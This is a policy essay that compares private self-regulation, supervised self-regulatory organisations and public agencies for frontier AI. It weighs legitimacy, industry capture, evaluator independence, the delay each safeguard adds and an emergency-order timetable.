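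| Defense Production Act agreement | Medical supplies, 2020 | 3 months from the public meeting | Companies that sign |
| Procurement conditions | Order on language models, 2025 | 8 months | Companies that sell to the government |

Procurement conditions put pressure on any developer that wants federal contracts, but a company that sells only to consumers, or gives its model away, can ignore them. A president could also cancel either the conditions or the agreement.

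### How the EU differs

EU law also restricts delegation to private bodies. In *Meroni* (1958), the European Court of Justice ruled that a public authority could not give such bodies wide discretion. Private European organisations therefore write technical standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the law only after the Commission has published a reference to that standard. The Commission keeps the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

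EU competition law leaves more room for arguments about public benefit. Companies can defend a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, and restricts competition no more than necessary. They judge this themselves, without needing a waiver in advance, but risk a fine if they are wrong. A joint safety test would meet these conditions more easily than a joint pause.

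### Starting soon or having power

None of the quick American routes can compel an unwilling developer to take part. SAFA could open as soon as its founders agree, and a Defense Production Act agreement could protect it a few months later, but Meta could still decline to join. Creating a body that can overrule Meta normally requires Congress to act, which means waiting for the legislators a private body was supposed to outpace.

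SAFA could open before Congress passes a statute, but companies outside it could keep releasing models until binding rules took effect. Suppose SAFA opens in January 2027, Congress passes a statute a year later, and the first binding rules take another eighteen months, as in horse racing. In the 30 months before the rules took effect in July 2029, a company outside SAFA that launches a model every four months could release seven.

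Congress could shorten the gap by writing SAFA's existing standards into the statute. This would avoid the nondelegation problem because Congress would have chosen the text. Companies would also already know what the standards required. Each later change would need the supervisor's approval. The voluntary phase would then save time even for companies that had refused to join, if the standards were good enough for Congress to adopt.

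## Who would hold a private body to account?

As planned, SAFA would answer mainly to the companies that set it up. A supervised SRO would also answer to a government agency, to the courts and, through Congress, to voters. Safeguards such as public comment and appeals would give outsiders more control over either body, but by rough estimate a full set would delay each rule by about two months if some steps overlap and nearly five if none do.

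### Two reasons to accept a rule

People may accept a rule because they had a say in making it, which the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf calls input legitimacy, or because it solves a problem they share, which he calls output legitimacy. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003), Scharpf argues that people who consider a rule-maker legitimate feel obliged to obey even when a rule hurts their interests and they could easily avoid punishment. A voluntary body has few ways to punish people, so it needs that sense of obligation more than a government does.

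An expert body would need a long time to prove its claim that it protects people well. Major accidents are so rare that, with only a dozen developers, researchers would need centuries of data to see whether a regulator had halved the risk. In the early years, the public would have to trust that the experts were competent. Acting quickly supports the experts' claim when they get a safeguard in place before attackers arrive, but undermines it when they rush out a bad rule.

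SAFA's members could claim that they had a say. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, cites a maxim of Roman law that someone who has consented cannot claim damages. Google's consent would justify holding Google to a strict test, but it would not justify the danger to a town's water supply if the test was too easy, because the townspeople did not consent. Acting quickly makes it harder to ask them, since a week's consultation is long enough for a company with full-time lawyers but too short for most unions or patients' groups.

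Americans like the idea of expert oversight. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites one survey in which 56% would entrust AI guardrails to "independent subject matter experts" and another in which 86% wanted mandatory independent safety standards even if these slowed development. The 56% comes from Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organisations. Respondents may feel differently about experts paid by the AI companies.

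*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds "throughput" legitimacy, which an institution earns by working openly and accountably. A private body could earn much of this. But *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) cites the law professor Rory Van Loo's point that companies can adopt fair procedures and still lack the authority that comes from the consent of the governed.

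Scharpf also thinks that doing well on one ground cannot fully make up for failing on another. Democracies let independent central banks and regulators make policy, but a legislature sets their purposes and can reverse their decisions or end their independence, which links them indirectly to voters. An SRO created by Congress would have the same link, but SAFA would not.

### Capture by the companies that pay

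Many critics fear that companies would control a regulator they pay for. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, accepts that SROs could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Tom Wheeler, in *The empty national AI policy framework*, writes that "power does not regulate itself" and asks whether the holders of that power or democratic institutions will write the rules for AI. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, dismissed the companies' September accord and called big tech's self-regulation "a proven failure".

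Some of these critics would still include the industry. In *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, Wheeler and Levin (2024) proposed a supervised process for developing standards, a market that rewards companies for exceeding them, and continuing oversight of compliance. This is similar to a supervised SRO. Much of the dispute is about who should have final authority.

Defenders reply that every kind of regulation risks capture. According to Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and an SRO would replace this with a formal, public process in which the government and outsiders have set roles. This is a good defense of a supervised SRO, although companies could still lobby the supervisor in private. It does not apply to SAFA, because its planners have left the government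 out.

A small membership makes capture more likely. Joseph Hoefer points out in the Washington Examiner that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI body might begin with a handful. If one of five members stopped cooperating, the body would lose a large share of its money and technical knowledge. Thomas expects rivalry between members to help, because some member will always want a given rule enforced against the others. But it would not help where all the members want the same thing, such as light rules for models they use only in-house.

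### Rivals outside the room

Rules can also protect large companies from small ones. Suppose a required set of tests costs $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of costs for a developer that spends $10 billion a year and 10% for one that spends $100 million. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, warns that companies can use "safety" to keep competitors out, because frightening risks make this easier to justify.

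Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, makes the same charge against government regulation. He thinks leading AI companies support it because it would protect them from new entrants, and he prefers an SRO with strong legal guardrails against cartels. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have backed both federal rules and a private body this year, so their support is weak evidence of which would protect them more.

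The best answer is to give SRO members no say in the rules for their smaller rivals. Thomas would leave companies that deploy open-weight models out of the SRO and have the supervisor write their rules. The supervisor could also keep a register of approved open-weight models, tested at public expense. Those companies would have no vote in the SRO, but their competitors could not vote on the rules that apply to them.

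Some rules would still burden open-weight developers most, because they cannot monitor or recall the copies that other people run. A stricter test before release may therefore be fair, provided the body explains what danger the test addresses and considers other ways to reduce it.

### Experts who need the companies

Even an honest expert can depend on the company he is judging. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators usually work under confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe models risk losing access or receiving legal threats, and some have called for a legal safe harbour to protect them.

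Suppose an evaluation firm earns 60% of its income from one developer. The firm might soften a finding even if the developer never threatens it, because losing the next contract could cost it most of its income. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them.

Good contracts would reduce the pressure on evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing access rights in advance, so that a developer cannot withdraw access when an evaluator starts to find problems. It also warns that a developer's control over evaluators' notes can undermine their independence. A self-regulatory organization with mandatory membership could impose the same terms on every developer, which a lone evaluator cannot do. In this respect, a strong organization would make experts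 more independent than they are now.

Critics can have similar ties. Brookings, which published Wheeler's essay, discloses that it receives unrestricted donations from Google, Amazon and Meta. It says the donations did not influence the findings, and the disclosure lets readers judge that for themselves.

### Secrecy and value judgements

A body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities has to keep some findings secret, but companies can use the same reason to hide embarrassing results. The body can limit this by publishing its decision, the kind of danger and the strength of the evidence, while withholding the method. Someone outside the body also has to see the full file and confirm that the withheld material needs to be secret.

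Value judgements are harder to spot. Suppose one safeguard setting blocks 95% of dangerous biology requests and wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate ones, while a stricter setting blocks 99% and wrongly refuses 10%. Out of a million legitimate requests, the stricter setting wrongly refuses 80,000 more, some of them from people working on vaccines. Experts can measure all of this, but their expertise does not determine which setting is better. If they announce only that the stricter setting is "the technical standard", the public will not know that they made a value judgement.

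Choosing which risks to measure is also political. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the public to distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Wilkins worries that attention to existential risk will crowd out more immediate harms, and wants workers and civil society to take part. Defenders can reply that a narrow body will do its job better and that other institutions can deal with employment. That defence works if somebody accountable has set the body's limits. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers decide which systems need independent checks, and would not let the verifiers decide which risks deserve regulation.

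*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that AI laboratories currently define safety, judge whether they have met their own definition and interpret the results. SAFA would move these decisions from one company to several. That would be an improvement if the companies check each other, but it would not add anyone to represent the public.

### Do public regulators do better?

Most of the same objections apply to public regulators. Dickinson argues that capture is especially likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who realise they know too little ask for help, often from experts who work for the companies those officials regulate.

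Public regulators can also become political. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, takes this as a warning. Since the Supreme Court's June decision on removals, almost every federal agency answers to the White House, so an AI agency would too. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls the White House's current control over releases ad hoc. The White House's unpublished testing framework is at least as secret as anything SAFA has planned.

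Voters can remove a president, and Congress can rewrite an agency's powers. These controls are slow and crude, since nobody votes on the basis of a hacking test alone, but they do not depend on the regulator's consent.

Gadinis wants independent experts to write the standards and outside auditors to check companies against them, as in accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up an international committee in London to write accounting standards, which he describes as a club for its first 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. From 2001 a new board had full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but not over its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

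This is probably the best model for limiting the influence of both companies and presidents. Because regulators from several countries share the veto, no single government controls the appointments. It might also reassure US allies, whom the Council on Foreign Relations expects to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry. But the accounting committee took 28 years to become independent, and it did so because a public agency had something it wanted. AI companies would need a similar incentive, such as a promise that governments will accept SAFA's standards only if its members give up control of the board.

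### What would each safeguard cost?

The table estimates how many days each safeguard would add to the process of making an ordinary rule, not counting the time needed to set up the safeguard. No AI body has operated with these safeguards, so the figures are rough guesses.

| Safeguard | Days added per rule | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Independent majority on the board | 7 | Rules that suit only the members |
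| Industry-wide funding | 0 | One company threatening to withhold money |
| Limits on changing jobs | 0, but slower hiring | Staff who hope to work for a company they examine |
| Public comment | 30 | Ignoring people who have no seat |
| Published reasons | 14 | Hidden value judgements and weak evidence |
| Appeal | 0 to 60 | Mistakes and unfair treatment |
| Government backstop | 10 to 30 | Weak rules, or none |

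**An independent majority** adds about a week of delay because staff have to explain each rule to governors who do not build models. It will not help if the governors are only formally independent. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a concern about FINRA's board called "composition drift", in which the public members' changing conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from public priorities. Gadinis adds that OpenAI's nonprofit board, designed to check the chief executive, collapsed when it tried to do so. Governors therefore need to serve fixed terms and regularly disclose their interests.

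**Industry-wide funding** takes time to arrange but causes no delay afterwards. Thomas would charge the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no developer could cut the budget by resigning. A 0.1% levy on hypothetical annual sales of $200 billion would raise $200 million. The statute would set upper and lower limits on the levy. The Council on Foreign Relations would go further and keep all industry money away from the people who define "safe", while letting AI companies pay for shared testing tools.

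**Limits on changing jobs** are expensive for a body that competes for scarce engineers. Suppose it employs 200 engineers at $1 million a year each, a fifth of them leave every year, and it pays each leaver a full year's salary to stay away from the companies they examined. That costs $40 million a year, or 20% of the payroll. A shorter ban, or one that covers only the companies an engineer personally examined, would cost less. Engineers on loan from member companies could help write tests but should not examine their own employer or its rivals. Past jobs are an imperfect guide to how a regulator will act. Tom Wheeler ran trade associations for the cable and mobile phone industries before he chaired the Federal Communications Commission. Under him, the commission adopted internet rules that the largest carriers fought in court.

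**Public comment** gives people without a seat on the body a chance to object, and thirty days is probably the shortest period that a small organisation can use. The body should wait that long before changing what counts as passing, but it can correct a broken test question without waiting.

Publishing reasons for a decision takes another two weeks, mostly spent answering the comments. The delay is worthwhile because a court or journalist cannot question a decision that nobody has explained. For the biology safeguard, the body would have to publish both error rates and explain why it preferred one setting.

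An appeal does not delay a rule that stays in force in the meantime. Thomas's plan allows up to three appeals, the first to the SRO's own board. A company could delay a rule with a weak case if every appeal suspended it, but a small developer might go out of business before winning if none did. The body could suspend a rule only when the company shows that it would otherwise suffer lasting damage and offers a temporary safeguard.

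**A government backstop** takes ten days if the supervisor's experts have followed the drafting and thirty if they have not. It is the only item in the table that deals with a private body that fails to act. It also links the public to the rule through elected officials, which brings a risk of political interference.

The safeguards add 141 days if they run one after another, the supervisor is slow, and the rule is suspended during appeals. They add 61 days if the supervisor works alongside the drafters and the rule stays in force during appeals. Keeping the rule in force accounts for 60 of the 80 days saved. A company that launches a model every four months would release at least one within 141 days, but might release none within 61.

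Safeguards against abuse can block rules as well as delay them. Scharpf notes that they create more points at which somebody can block a decision, and so reduce a government's capacity to act. If a board, a supervisor and an appeal panel each independently approve 90% of good rules, only about 73% pass all three. Comment periods and published reasons don't have this effect because they let people object without giving them a veto.

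Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, would reserve the most demanding review for decisions to block a model. A model with a minor fault could get a provisional certificate and a deadline for repairs. He would also split the work among several specialised bodies, each overseen by officials who know the subject, such as health officials for biological risks. That would limit the damage if any one body were captured, but a model that raised concerns in three fields might need three approvals.

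Hoefer would have any mandatory system expire after five years unless Congress renews it. This would force elected politicians to review the body's record without slowing down individual rules. However, companies could wait for the system to expire, and a deadlock in Congress could leave no regulator.

### A three-day restriction

Sixty-one days is too long when an attack may be imminent. Suppose a tester finds that models from five companies can use a popular tool for controlling industrial equipment to disable safety valves at chemical plants. An SRO with emergency powers could follow this hypothetical timetable.

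| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The tester reports the flaw |
| 2 | An emergency panel with an independent majority votes to suspend the tool for customers who have not verified their identity |
| 3 | The supervisor approves, the order takes effect, and the body publishes who must obey it and when it ends |
| 8 | The body publishes its reasons, without the details an attacker would need, and invites comments |
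| 15 | Reviewers who took no part in the order hear challenges |
| 17 | The order lapses unless the body has published its reasons and the reviewers uphold it |
| 107 | An order that the reviewers upheld expires |

Because the order would end automatically on day 17, the body would lose the restriction if it could not explain it. If the reviewers agreed, the order would continue for another 90 days. On day 3, when the order took effect, the body would start drafting an ordinary rule to replace it. With 30 days for drafting and 61 for the safeguards, that rule would be ready on day 94, before the order expired. The body could not issue the same order again without new evidence. If the reviewers were late and the danger was real, the supervisor could extend the order for a week, in public and under its own name.

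The five developers could challenge the order, and so could any company outside the SRO that had to obey it. A chemical manufacturer that relies on the tool should also have that right, because it would lose production while the tool was off. After the reviewers ruled, any of these parties could take the case to the supervisor and then to court.

People who live near the plants also need a way to challenge the body's decisions. If only companies can appeal, reviewers will never hear about orders that are too weak. Residents may not know about the danger, so the statute could create a public advocate with access to the secret evidence and the right to contest a decision to end the restriction.

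The emergency procedure should be available only for tightening rules. In October 2008, as bank shares were collapsing, European governments pressed the international accounting board to relax its rules on how banks value their assets. The board did so within days, without its usual consultation, which allowed some banks to report smaller losses. Its members gave way even though they were full-time and independent of the firms they regulated. An AI body could face similar pressure to waive a test for a model that the government wanted quickly.

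SAFA could copy much of this timetable by having its members promise in advance to obey emergency orders. But it would have no supervisor to approve the order or see the secret file, unless the members invited one. The chemical manufacturer and the residents would have no right to appeal. If one of the five developers had not joined SAFA, that developer's customers could keep using the tool.
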